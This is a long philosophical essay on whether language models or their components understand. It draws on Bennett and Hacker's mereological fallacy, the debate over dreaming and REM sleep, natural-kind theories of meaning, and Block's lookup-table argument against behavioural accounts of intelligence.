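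Bennett and Hacker hold that psychological words apply to the whole rather than its parts, but they don't claim that minds are too mysterious to be mechanical. A clock keeps time by entirely mechanical means, yet its fusee, the cone-shaped pulley that evens out the force of the spring, does not keep time. Bennett and Hacker also accept that parts sometimes share the attributes of wholes. A leg can hurt as well as a person, and the stomach digests food. So they have to show for each psychological word that it applies only to the whole.

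They appeal to behaviour again for believing and knowing. A small girl who sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it can be said to think that the cat is under the sofa. A region of her brain can't search for the cat or look puzzled when it isn't there, so it satisfies none of the criteria for believing something, even in a rudimentary way. The second argument therefore depends on the third step of the first. If the criteria of understanding lie in behaviour, only something that can behave is a candidate for understanding.

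They treat information in the brain in the same way. The biologist J. Z. Young wrote that the brain contains knowledge just as books do. Bennett and Hacker reply that a book contains information because people wrote it down in a language that others can read. A scientist can learn about past weather from a tree's rings, but nobody recorded the weather there, and the tree doesn't know about it. In their view the brain is like the tree. They likewise argue that although points in the field of vision correspond to points on the surface of the visual cortex, this correspondence isn't a map, because nobody in the cortex could read it.

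Bennett and Hacker think that neuroscientists who ignore conceptual questions give explanations that explain nothing. Their main example is patients whose surgeons have cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain. If such a patient's left hand picks out a picture that he cannot name, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga would say that one half of his brain is ignorant of what the other half saw. But that nearly restates what they were trying to explain. At least part of the explanation is that the halves have different functions and the surgeon cut the connection between them. One can accept this and still use "the left half doesn't know" as a convenient summary, as long as nobody takes it for a further cause.

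Even if this criticism is right, neuroscience's discoveries still stand. Bennett and Hacker call the brain the vehicle of a person's abilities, meaning that a person couldn't do what she does without the right brain structures. A researcher who has written that the temporal lobe understands words can instead write that people need it to understand words, and her data will support the new sentence better.

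### "This attention head knows the subject of the sentence"

AI researchers talk about the parts of language models in the same way. An attention head is a component that lets a model use earlier words when it processes a later one. At each word, the head computes a weight aⱼ for that word and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. Its output is the sum Σ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a list of numbers the head computes from word j.

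Suppose a language model is given the words "The keys to the cabinet" and is about to produce a verb. One attention head gives most of its weight to "keys", and the model produces "are". When researchers delete the head, the model produces "is", as though the cabinet were the subject. Someone might report that the head knows the subject of the sentence.

The report is a clear mistake by Bennett and Hacker's standards, because the head can't say what a subject is, correct a child's grammar or notice that it has been misled. The researchers could report everything they found more carefully by writing that the head passes on information from the subject, and that the model uses this information to choose the verb.

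Noble suggests testing a new use of a word in science by imagining the opposite claim and asking whether any experiment could decide between the two. If "knows the subject" means only that deleting the head makes the verb go wrong, the claim passes, because researchers can run that experiment. But if two people agree about every such experiment and still argue over whether the head really knows, the claim fails. Saying that the model gets its grammar right because it contains a head that knows grammar doesn't help either, because we would still need to ask how the head does it. Ryle's intellectualist faces the same problem, since he explains each clever act by another clever act behind it.

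Bennett and Hacker say that people who ascribe psychological attributes to computers are mistaken but do not commit a mereological fallacy, because a computer isn't a part of an animal. So they can't dismiss "the model understands the question" on the same grounds as "the attention head understands the question", and they need a separate argument about the whole model.

Bennett and Hacker note that people used to get the results of calculations from a slide rule, yet nobody supposes that a slide rule calculates. To calculate in the literal sense, they say, one must grasp many concepts, follow rules and understand operations, and "Computers do not and cannot". This is convincing for slide rules, but less so for a system that answers the question, explains the method when asked, and finds the mistake in somebody else's working. These are, or at least look like, the kinds of performance that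 Hacker lists as criteria of understanding.

Bennett and Hacker could reply that a text counts as an explanation only if whoever produced it grasps the concepts in it. But then we would have to establish that grasp before counting the text as an explanation, so explaining could no longer be one of the criteria for the grasp. A better reply would appeal to the circumstances in which the words are used. A child who asks for the butter wants some, and has spent years at tables with other people. A language model has no such life. Bennett and Hacker might add that it satisfies some of the criteria and fails others. They say the same of a small girl who calls her father a doctor without quite knowing what a doctor is, and they allow that she believes it in an attenuated sense.

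Bennett and Hacker's general principle is that it makes sense to ascribe an attribute to something only if it makes sense to describe it as behaving in a way that exhibits the attribute. It makes no sense to describe an oyster as explaining a joke, but people describe chatbots that way every day. If these descriptions make sense, it can be true or false that a chatbot understands the joke, and facts about its workings may be evidence either way. Bennett and Hacker would probably call the descriptions a manner of speaking, like saying that a slow computer is thinking things over.

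What counts as the whole is also less obvious for a model than for an animal. It might be the network, the network running in one particular conversation, or a product that includes a search engine and a second model that checks the first one's answers. If understanding belongs only to wholes, we have to decide which of these is the whole, and the rule about parts doesn't help with that.

### Dennett and Searle reply

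Daniel Dennett and John Searle answered Bennett and Hacker at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in New York. Sage reports in *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, a review of the 2007 book of the same name, that the session lasted three hours. The book prints extracts from Bennett and Hacker's original work, followed by the exchange.

Dennett (2007), in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*, accepted the criticism that it's wrong to ascribe fully fledged beliefs or pains to a brain. But he thought it was an empirical fact that parts of the brain engage in processes "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", and that this likeness justifies extending those words to them. In his view, a part of someone's brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor.

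Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, describes how Dennett applies the stance to the brain by ascribing ever simpler psychological attributes to it. He divides a clever agent into less and less clever ones, until they are so stupid that a simple machine could do their jobs. That would avoid positing a little man in the head, because no part is as clever as the whole.

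Bennett and Hacker reply that a theory about parts that sort of believe things can only sort of explain anything. They joke that brains and oceans are alike too, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them, which is a good objection to anyone who rests the whole case on likeness. But they also admit that scientists have often extended concepts by analogy with good results. Modelling electricity on the flow of water, for example, gave scientists a mathematical theory that they could test. So the disagreement is partly about whether talk of believing has been equally useful in neuroscience, which scientists are better placed than philosophers to judge. In the case of the attention head, the useful step was the experiment of deleting it, and the researchers could have thought of this without the word "knows".

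Searle defends a bolder view, that consciousness is a property of the brain. One of his objections is that the brain is part of a person's body but not part of the person, so attributing consciousness to the brain doesn't confuse a part with the whole. Bennett and Hacker answer that the brain is certainly part of the human being. They compare it to London, which was part of the United Kingdom when the country belonged to the European Union, but was not itself a member.

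His more serious objection is that they confuse evidence with fact. *Do Brains Think?* quotes him as saying that old-fashioned behaviourists mistook behavioural evidence of mental states for the states themselves. He thinks Wittgenstein's followers make a subtler version of the same mistake with criteria. Bennett and Hacker deny this, because a person can be in pain without showing it, and being in pain does not consist in behaving in the characteristic way.

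That answer shows that they aren't behaviourists, but it leaves room for another objection. If understanding doesn't consist in the behaviour that shows it, someone may suggest that it consists in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The criteria alone don't exclude this, since they are only evidence. To exclude it, Bennett and Hacker have to rely on their view that understanding is akin to an ability and their claim that abilities differ from the structures that make them possible. Searle's objection therefore doesn't refute their position, but it shows that the argument about criteria isn't enough to establish it.

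Searle also warned that their views would be disastrous for science, because nobody who accepted them could investigate how the brain causes conscious visual experiences. This seems exaggerated. Bennett and Hacker would describe this research as the study of what has to happen in an animal's brain for the animal to see, and the experiments could be the same.

### Are the ordinary meanings binding?

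The philosopher Paul Churchland, who reviewed the first edition in *Cleansing Science* (2005), had long argued that our everyday psychological words belong to a theory. People use it to predict each other's behavior, for instance that someone who wants a drink and believes there is beer in the fridge will go to the fridge. If this theory is wrong, the criteria that Bennett and Hacker rely on are just the parts of it that we have not yet thought to question, and neuroscientists are entitled to revise them.

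Bennett and Hacker deny that the everyday concepts are theoretical. They also reject the view, which they associate with the philosopher W. V. Quine, that there is no real distinction between conceptual truths and empirical ones. They point out that zoologists did not confirm that vixens are female by the success of their theories, and that a zoologist who announced the discovery of a male vixen would have misunderstood the word. But nearly every speaker would give the same definition of "vixen", and "understand" has no such definition. Churchland can therefore accept the point about vixens and still doubt that understanding is connected that firmly with passing the butter.

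Carrie Figdor goes further than Dennett. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she defends a position she calls Literalism, according to which biologists who say that neurons or fruit flies decide are not stretching the word, and mean the same kind of thing that people do when they decide. Part of her case is that scientists use the same mathematical models for both. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence about two options builds up in small noisy steps:

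dx = v dt + s dW

Here x is the balance of evidence so far, v is the average rate at which it grows, and s dW is random noise. The decision comes when x reaches an upper or a lower limit. Psychologists developed the model for human choices, and biologists later found that it also fits how fruit flies tell apart different strengths of a smell.

A shared equation is some evidence of a shared structure, but not always of a shared nature. The same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and the current in certain circuits, which doesn't show that the current bounces. Figdor also needs the premise that "decide" names the structure in the model. Even if this is true of deciding, psychologists have fitted no comparable model of understanding to people, so there is none for others to try on a network.

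In her chapter *The Nonsense View*, Figdor argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards, and that neuroscientists who know about it do not accept it. One such argument might be that if a word's meaning depends on how competent speakers use it, then neuroscientists' usage counts too, and they constantly say that neurons decide and represent things. Bennett and Hacker can answer that scientists may give an old word a new use, provided they stop drawing the conclusions that depended on the old one.

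In *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, Smit and Hacker (2014) also concede that the mereological fallacy isn't strictly a fallacy, since a fallacy is an invalid argument and "the brain believes" is not an argument. The phrase is an illicit predication, meaning that it applies a word to a subject that cannot take it. They still think the loose name is fair because the bad predication leads to bad inferences.

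The criticism is most useful when it is about the inferences that "knows" normally supports. If a girl knows that the cat is under the sofa, we can normally infer that she could tell us where it is and would be surprised to find it in the garden. If a researcher says that an attention head knows which word is the subject, we can't draw inferences like these. We can't even infer that the head will find the subject of the next sentence, because it might only have responded to whichever word came second. A researcher who doesn't draw these inferences can say "knows" without much harm.

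### What shows that an analysis is right?

Both critics and defenders of Bennett and Hacker make claims about what words mean that no experiment so far described would settle. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) uses this difficulty to argue against the view that conceptual analysis comes before science. If philosophers decide what makes sense before scientists investigate what is true, then scientific results can't show whether the philosophers decided correctly. Philosophers would need their own standard, and apparently special expertise in applying it, and Stokhof doubts that it is clear what this would be. He points out that scientists also analyse the concepts they work with and psychologists study concepts experimentally. He proposes instead that concepts such as understanding travel from one setting to another.

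Hacker answers that a philosopher never has to wait for more information because, as a speaker of the language, he already knows everything he needs to. He reminds other speakers of what they would and wouldn't say, and they realise something about their own concepts that they had missed. An analysis is right if competent speakers recognise it as an account of how they use the word. For example, Hacker claims that no one can be interrupted in the middle of believing something, and we can check this by trying to think of a counterexample.

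This works well where speakers agree. Dennett complains in his title that philosophers who describe how people talk are doing a kind of anthropology, and doing it naively if they consult only their own sense of what sounds right. That seems unfair to Hacker's easier examples. An experienced chess player doesn't need a survey to know how the king moves. But the rules of chess are written down, and where speakers differ, a philosopher who reports only his own usage will not notice the variation. Keestra and Cowley (2011) make this objection to Bennett and Hacker in *Concepts – Not just yardsticks, but also heuristics*. They doubt that competent speakers share a single concept of something as disputed as consciousness, and suggest scientists can use the ambiguities as hints about what to investigate.

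Keestra and Cowley accept the rule against ascribing psychological attributes to parts because they think the components of a mechanism need their own vocabulary, regardless of what ordinary usage permits. A neuroscientist could adopt the rule for that reason without settling any dispute about meaning.

Competent speakers agree that a woman who follows instructions, answers questions and explains her answers has understood them, and that a slide rule understands nothing, but they disagree about a language model that explains its answers well and has never talked with anyone in person. If a philosopher tells them that the model obviously understands, or obviously can't, many of them won't recognise this as a description of how they already use the word. In such a case his analysis is a proposal about how to use it, and he will have to give reasons, some of which may well concern how the model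 works.

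## Can a scientific discovery change what counts as understanding?

Churchland held that neuroscientists may revise the everyday criteria for psychological words, and some scientists came close to doing so with dreaming. We normally learn that someone dreamt from what she says when she wakes up, just as we normally learn that she understood from what she says and does. In the 1950s, physiologists announced that they could detect dreams while people were still asleep. Philosophers then argued about whether the physiologists had discovered something about dreams or had begun to use the word "dream" for something else.

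### The doorbell experiment

Eugene Aserinsky, a doctoral student in Chicago, noticed that sleepers' eyes sometimes dart under their closed lids. The periods when this happens are now called rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. Aserinsky and his supervisor, Nathaniel Kleitman, guessed that the sleepers were looking at their dreams, so they woke ten people and asked whether they had been dreaming. *Dreaming and REM sleep* (Montangero, 2018) reports that the sleepers described a detailed dream after about three quarters of the 27 wakings during eye movements, compared with 9 per cent of the 23 other wakings.

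William Dement, another of Kleitman's students, ran a more thorough version with him, which they published in 1957. Seven men and two women slept in a laboratory with electrodes beside their eyes and on their scalps, though five of the nine supplied nearly all the data. When a doorbell rang near the bed, the sleepers said into a recorder whether they had been dreaming and, if so, what about. Nobody told them whether their eyes had been moving, and the experimenters did not speak to them until they had answered. According to Simply Psychology's *Dement and Kleitman (1957)*, people reported a dream after 152 of 191 wakings from REM sleep (80 per cent) and after 11 of 160 wakings from other sleep (7 per cent).

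Dement and Kleitman also woke people either 5 or 15 minutes after the eye movements began and asked them which it was. They were right 45 times out of 51 after 5 minutes and 47 times out of 60 after 15. The direction of the eye movements also seemed to fit the dreams. One sleeper whose eyes had moved from side to side had dreamed of watching two people throw tomatoes at each other, but this was the only case of purely horizontal movement.

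They concluded that recording eye movements measured dreaming objectively, without the forgetting and distortion that affect people's recollections. But their figures depended on what they counted as dreaming. According to Knowt's *Relation of Eye Movements During Sleep to Dream Activity*, a set of notes on the paper, they counted a sleeper as having dreamt only if she could give a coherent and fairly detailed description. When a sleeper woke from non-REM sleep with nothing to report, they concluded that she had not been dreaming, but they did not draw the same conclusion about the 39 wakings from REM sleep without a dream report. Montangero calls this inconsistent, because they could keep REM sleep as a sure sign of dreaming only by assuming that those sleepers had forgotten their dreams.

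They explained the 11 dreams from non-REM sleep as memories left over from the last REM period. They had some reason to think this, because five of the 11 came from just 17 wakings within eight minutes of the end of a REM period.

### Malcolm's objection

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm, a friend and former student of Wittgenstein, discussed these experiments in *Dreaming* (1959). He held that, in the basic sense of the word, the criterion for someone having had a dream is that "upon awaking he tells a dream". In his view, people get the concept from the practice of telling dreams. For example, a child wakes up and says that a bear was chasing her, and her parents teach her to say that she dreamt it. Malcolm denied that people get the concept by noticing a process in themselves. If they did, he argued, nobody could establish that different people meant the same process by "dreaming",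 or even that one person meant the same process each time.

The physiologists trusted eye movements because the movements matched what people said on waking, and Malcolm's argument against them starts from this fact. A later survey chapter, also called *Dreaming*, reports his view that physiological criteria could only be established and maintained by reference to waking testimony. If the physiologists nevertheless let eye movements overrule the testimony, they would have to tell a man who sincerely denied dreaming that he had dreamt for twenty minutes, and a woman who reported a long dream about a bear that she hadn't dreamt at all. Malcolm thought these verdicts make no sense by the ordinary standard. Anyone who accepts them has therefore introduced a new concept under an old word, and hasn't discovered anything about dreams in the old sense.

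Malcolm thought that once someone has sincerely told a dream, there is no further question about whether she really had it. He did not mean that people make up their dreams as they wake. But ordinary speakers do seem to accept that someone can have a dream and never tell it. If a man shouts "Get the ladder!" in his sleep and remembers nothing in the morning, his wife may well say that he was dreaming, without having learned from a physiologist to talk that way.

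### Better tests and unseen causes

In "Dreaming and 'Depth Grammar'" (1962), Hilary Putnam replied to Malcolm that scientists who adopt a new test for something need not have changed the meaning of its name. Suppose a woman asks her doctor whether she has a certain disease, which doctors diagnose by its rash. Before the doctor answers, a laboratory announces a more reliable blood test, and the doctor uses it to give her a result. By Malcolm's reasoning, the doctor has answered a different question from the one she asked, but neither of them would think the question had changed. If a new test always brought a new concept, nobody could find a better test for the same thing.

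In *Operationalism and Ordinary Language*, Chihara and Fodor (1965) attacked the idea that psychological words need criteria. They read Wittgenstein as an operationalist, someone who thinks that the tests for applying a word give it its meaning, and argued that this led him to a form of behaviourism. Hacker and other followers of Wittgenstein reject that reading, but one of Chihara and Fodor's arguments works even if they were wrong about Wittgenstein.

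A cloud chamber is a box of damp vapour in which a charged particle leaves a trail of droplets. Physicists trust the trail as evidence of the particle because their theory of particles and vapours explains it better than anything else does. The trail is not a criterion, because it isn't what physicists mean by "charged particle". It isn't a symptom in Wittgenstein's sense either, since nobody has observed the particles separately and found that trails tend to accompany them. If this is right, evidence doesn't have to rest on a definition or an observed correlation. Bennett and Hacker assume that it does when they argue for putting conceptual questions first, because they say that checking correlations has to end in a criterion.

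Dreams that happen during sleep could be like the particles, known through what they explain. Montangero lists several findings that fit this view. People who wake abruptly report longer and richer dreams than people who wake gradually, which would be odd if they composed the dreams while waking up. A sound or touch that reaches a sleeper up to three minutes before she wakes can appear in the dream she reports. People with a disorder that lets them move during REM sleep often act in ways that match the dreams they report afterwards. All of this has a simple explanation if dreams occur during sleep. Malcolm doesn't offer another, though he can still say that the question of when a dream occurred has no sense.

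Malcolm was right that the physiologists had to start from what people say. But they can still sometimes trust other evidence over those reports, just as a doctor can trust a blood test over a rash.

### The eye-movement test fails

In this case, though, people's reports did overrule the new test. In a 1959 study, people reported dreams after 34 per cent of awakenings from non-REM sleep. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, a review of such experiments, gives figures of 53 per cent for those who usually remembered their dreams and 17 per cent for those who seldom did. Montangero sorts 21 publications by date and finds that the average rate for non-REM sleep rose from 4.5 per cent in the Chicago group's work of the 1950s to 38 per cent in other laboratories in the 1960s and 67 per cent between 1979 and 1998.

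Later experiments have also found that people recall dreams more often from REM than from non-REM sleep, but the gap is much smaller than the one Dement and Kleitman found. In *The influence of intentions on dream content*, sleepers recalled a dream after 51 of 59 wakings from REM sleep and 35 of 58 from stage 2, the non-REM stage that takes up about half the night. Brain injuries separate dreaming from REM sleep more sharply. Some patients lose REM sleep after brainstem damage but still report dreams, while others stop reporting dreams after forebrain damage although their REM sleep is normal.

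Part of the rise came from a change in what researchers counted as a dream. Dement and Kleitman had left out vague or fragmentary reports, whereas several later researchers thought that a lack of coherence was typical of dreams. In what researchers call a white dream, someone wakes up feeling that she has been dreaming but can't recall anything about it. In *Structural differences between REM and non-REM dream reports assessed by graph analysis*, about 15 per cent of wakings from stage 2 sleep produced a white dream. It is unclear whether these sleepers meet Malcolm's criterion, because they say that they dreamt but have no dream to tell.

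If scientists had defined dreaming as REM sleep in 1957, a dream from non-REM sleep would have been a contradiction in terms, and nobody could have discovered how common such dreams are. Some came close to doing this. Dement called a 1960 paper "The effect of dream deprivation", although he had deprived people of REM sleep, and Montangero complains that most sleep physiologists ignored the evidence against equating the two for about forty years. Malcolm was right to be suspicious of the equation. But the scientists who refuted it also studied dreams with electrodes and doorbells, and they learned a good deal about when people dream.

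### Water, gold and angina

In the 1970s, Putnam and Saul Kripke independently developed a theory of meaning that explains how a discovery can correct our criteria. It applies to natural-kind terms, words such as "water" and "gold" for kinds of thing that exist whether or not anyone classifies them. On this theory, speakers use samples to fix what "gold" refers to. Something is gold if it has the same underlying structure as most of the samples, even if nobody yet knows what that structure is. Colour and weight only help people recognise gold.

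A merchant in 1500 who bought iron pyrites as gold was wrong even then, because he meant to buy the same stuff that everyone else's gold was made of. Chemists who later explained his mistake had not changed the meaning of "gold". Putnam made the same point about water by imagining a distant planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He held that this liquid isn't water and wouldn't have been water in 1750 either, when nobody could have told the difference. If "dream" works this way, it refers to whatever state underlies the clear cases of dreaming, and scientists can discover that a person was in that state even if she woke with no dream to report.

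Wittgenstein remarks that a symptom of a disease can become its definition, and in §79 of the *Investigations* he makes the same point about scientific definitions in general. This suggests a different account of such discoveries. The doctors in his example could have begun by calling any inflammation of that sort angina, then made the bacillus the criterion for angina once they had found it.

Putnam and Wittgenstein would disagree about a patient who had an inflamed throat but not the bacillus, and who saw a doctor the year before the bacillus was discovered. Putnam's theory implies that the doctor was mistaken when she diagnosed him with angina, while Wittgenstein's account implies that she was right by the definition then in use, which her colleagues have since replaced. Whether she was right may depend on what she meant by "angina". She was wrong if she meant whatever was making her patients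 ill, but right if she meant the condition of their throats. Wittgenstein would add that she had probably never decided which she meant.

In §354 he warns against concluding from these shifts that there are only symptoms. We learn from experience that it rains when the barometer falls. Because our impressions can deceive us, it may seem that we also learn from experience that it rains when we feel wet and cold and see the drops. He replies that when they deceive us, what we wrongly seem to see is still rain, and that this connection between the look and the word rests on a definition. So any particular criterion can change, but they can't all have been mere correlations from the beginning.

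### Is understanding a natural kind?

The claim that a machine never really understood a word could be a scientific discovery if "understand" works like "gold". But if "understand" works as Wittgenstein thought "angina" did, we may only have decided to stop saying that the machine understands.

The signs of understanding tend to go together, which is one reason to think that understanding is a natural kind. A woman who uses the word "mortgage" properly can usually explain it too, and she will notice if her son confuses it with rent. Gold is yellow, heavy and slow to corrode because of the structure of its atoms, and perhaps one thing in people also explains why the signs of understanding go together. If psychologists found it, they could use it to judge doubtful cases, such as a pupil who freezes in exams or a salesman who may only have picked up the phrases.

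But understanding may be more like being a good swimmer. One woman swims well because she has long arms and large lungs, another because her technique is excellent, and a penguin swims better than either with a quite different body. If a woman has swum the Channel, no discovery about her muscles could show that she is a poor swimmer. Discovering that a boat had towed her might show it, even though good swimmers share no hidden structure.

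We can test the comparison with gold by imagining a surprising discovery. If a jeweller finds that a ring contains no gold atoms, it isn't a gold ring, however good it looks. Now suppose a neurologist finds that a retired teacher, who has spoken English all her life, processes it completely differently from everyone else. Hardly anyone would conclude that she has never understood English, just as hardly anyone would conclude from a scan that the child who recites the alphabet perfectly doesn't know it. This suggests that we don't use "understand" as we use "gold", at least when we talk about each other.

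A defender of the natural-kind view can reply that the neurologist described the teacher's brain in too much detail. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch share hardly any parts, yet each has something that swings or vibrates at a steady rate and something that counts the beats. Perhaps the teacher's brain and other people's brains are alike in some such way. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory much harder to apply to anything that isn't human. The people who clearly understand English are all made of cells, were all once children, and presumably have brains that go through some of the same steps when they hear a sentence. A neural network could go through those steps too, without being made of cells or having been a child. Chemists had good reasons to classify water by its molecules, because the molecules explain most of what water does. Nobody has yet shown that one level of description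 explains as much about understanding.

This would probably not have troubled Putnam. In the 1960s he also argued that pain can't be a particular physical state of the brain, since an octopus may feel pain even though its brain is very different from ours. So he was not generally committed to the view that mental terms refer to physical structures the way "water" does.

### If people understand in several ways

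Psychologists might find that humans understand sentences by two or more mechanisms that have little in common. People would then have to decide what to do with the word "understand", and they have dealt with similar discoveries in different ways. In the nineteenth century, the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that jade is two minerals, now known as jadeite and nephrite, but jewellers went on calling both jade.

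Findings about memory persuaded psychologists to distinguish remembering events from learning skills, and they now use separate terms for them. For example, the American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events after a brain operation in 1953. But when the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he got better at it over three days, although he never remembered having tried it before. Psychologists had a good reason to make the distinction, because a person can lose one ability and keep the other.

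Domhoff (2005) reports that Mark Solms, who collected much of the evidence on dreaming from brain injuries, regards REM sleep as only the most frequent trigger for a forebrain network that produces dreams. An epileptic seizure during non-REM sleep can also set off a nightmare. So dreams could have several causes that all act through the same network, and someone who looked only at the triggers would exaggerate the differences between dreams.

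If understanding has several mechanisms with no common one underlying them, a person who lacks one might still understand by relying on another. It would also be harder to dismiss a machine merely because it works differently from us, since we would already work differently from each other. But this would not be evidence that the machine understands, because the existence of several mechanisms does not show that the machine has any of them.

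It would also matter whether the mechanisms fail in different circumstances. If one let people handle unfamiliar sentences and the other worked only for familiar ones, teachers would want to know which one a pupil was using, and they might well keep the word "understanding" for the first.

### Revising the concept and the mechanism in turn

Some philosophers of science think that neither the concept nor the mechanism has to be settled first. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson argue in *Discovering Complexity* (1993) that scientists who look for a mechanism often redescribe what they set out to explain. They call this reconstituting the phenomenon. Researchers begin with a rough description, find some of the parts responsible, and change the description when those parts don't do quite what it said. Then they go on looking. This is roughly what happened with memory, and the sleep researchers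 did something similar when they changed their minds about whether a fragmentary report should count as a dream.

Hasok Chang tells a longer story of this kind in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). At first people could judge hot and cold only by sensation. They came to trust simple instruments in which air or a liquid expands, partly because the instruments usually agreed with their sensations. Then they used the instruments to correct those sensations. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer gives one reading. Physicists later used their theories of heat to correct the thermometers. People had reason to accept each new standard only if it agreed with most earlier judgements, but once they accepted it, they could use it to overrule some of those judgements.

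Psychologists could treat understanding in the same way. They would start with people who everyone agrees have understood something, look for what these people's brains or methods have in common, and then use that to reconsider a few of the harder cases. This is more plausible than the claim that a mechanism could replace our present criteria all at once, and it explains how we could have to start from those criteria and still revise them later. But it requires fairly wide agreement about the easy cases. Nearly everyone agreed that boiling water is hotter than ice before there were thermometers. There is similar agreement about which people understand English, but much less about which machines do.

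A follower of Wittgenstein will object that revising a concept leaves the original question unanswered. If someone asks whether a machine understands and psychologists then give the word "understand" a new use, they can say whether it understands in the new sense, but that wasn't the question. This objection is serious against a large revision but less convincing against a small one, because an ordinary word leaves many cases undecided, and a person who asks about one of them may welcome a reason to decide it.

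Whether a revised concept answers the original question also depends on why someone asked it. A cook who wonders whether the oil is hot enough will do better with a thermometer than with her finger. But in a strong wind, a thermometer may badly mislead a man who asks how cold it is so that he can choose a coat. Similarly, a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil will cope with next year's work could reasonably accept a concept of understanding based on mechanisms if it predicts this better than an exam does. But a solicitor who asks whether Mrs Jones understood her consent form wants to know whether she realised what she was agreeing to. If she thought she was signing for a parcel, it will not help him to learn that she understood the form in some new sense.

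## Does it matter how correct answers are produced?

A teacher who finds an answer sheet under a pupil's desk changes her mind about whether he understands the material, but she still means the same thing by "understand". So the ordinary concept may already restrict where correct answers can come from. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that the concept of intelligence has this kind of restriction. By intelligence he meant having any thought or reason at all, not being clever. His argument also applies to understanding, since something that has no thoughts doesn't understand what it says.

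### A reply for every conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block wanted to refute the idea that intelligence is just the ability to behave this way, but he first improved the idea, because judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone mentioned her father, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

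Block therefore dropped the judge and considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He used the word "capacity" so that the view would cover a paralysed woman who can't type and a clever woman who prefers to seem stupid.

Block then described a machine with this capacity. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is finite, because English has finitely many words. The machine's programmers record all the ones in which the second party replies sensibly. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

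The machine replies sensibly to everything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. Two systems could therefore have the same actual and potential behaviour even though only one of them is intelligent.

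The idea is older than Block's paper. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces it to a remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956. McDermott also points out that the table would have to store delays. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so typing both answers equally fast would reveal that she was a machine.

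Block defends his view against the objection that it gives "intelligent" a new meaning by adding a condition about what goes on inside the system. He gives the example of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. When Jones's admirers learn this, they stop regarding his play as a sign of genius, and they don't have to redefine anything to do so.

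### How big would the table be?

Block assumes that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences of 20 words each. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of that length, and Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure he admits is arbitrary. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the programmers chose a single reply to each remark, only the other person's 50 sentences would multiply the possibilities, but they would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

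The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a conversation a table could cover. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. A table that can store N bits then covers a conversation of

t = log₂N / 16.7 seconds.

Each extra second of conversation makes the table about 100,000 times bigger. Shieber first supposes that we could store one bit in every cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. A table the size of the universe would then cover about 37 seconds, or about 27 seconds once we account for the time signals take to cross it. At a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a table with a radius of one mile would cover less than 6 seconds.

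Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, not physically possible. This works well against anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, because a definition has to fit imaginary cases too. It works less well against someone who treats conversation only as evidence of intelligence. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot read Turing this way, as claiming only that whatever does well in his test in the actual world thinks. On Shieber's figures, anything that talks sensibly for an hour isn't using a complete table, but it might still combine a smaller table with tricks like Weizenbaum's, as Block suggests.

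The size of the table also gives us a reason to distrust our reaction to it. Any list we could build would run out. The pupil with the answer sheet fails when the teacher changes the numbers, and Jones would probably lose if he had to play one decent opponent on his own. When we dismiss their performances, we may be thinking of what they couldn't do rather than of their method. Only an impossibly large table separates the method from such failures. Wittgenstein remarks in §142 of the *Investigations* that there would be no point in weighing cheese to fix its price if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Our word "understand" may similarly be unsuited to tables larger than the universe.

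### Defeating a claim without defining understanding

If Block is right, a mechanism can defeat a claim to understanding on conceptual grounds. Once we know that the machine only retrieves stored replies, we refuse to say that it understands, and our refusal doesn't rest on evidence that lookup tables seldom understand anything. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who holds that causal findings can only be symptoms, like the red patch that accompanies toothache.

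Discovering where an answer came from doesn't always show that understanding is absent, though. A teacher who finds the answer sheet loses her reason for thinking that the pupil understands, but the pupil may understand the work and have cheated because he was nervous. Block can conclude that his machine doesn't understand because he has described everything in it, which leaves no other part that could understand. Someone who finds that a language model memorised one answer is in the teacher's position, and Millière and Buckner argue that memorisation can't explain everything such models do.

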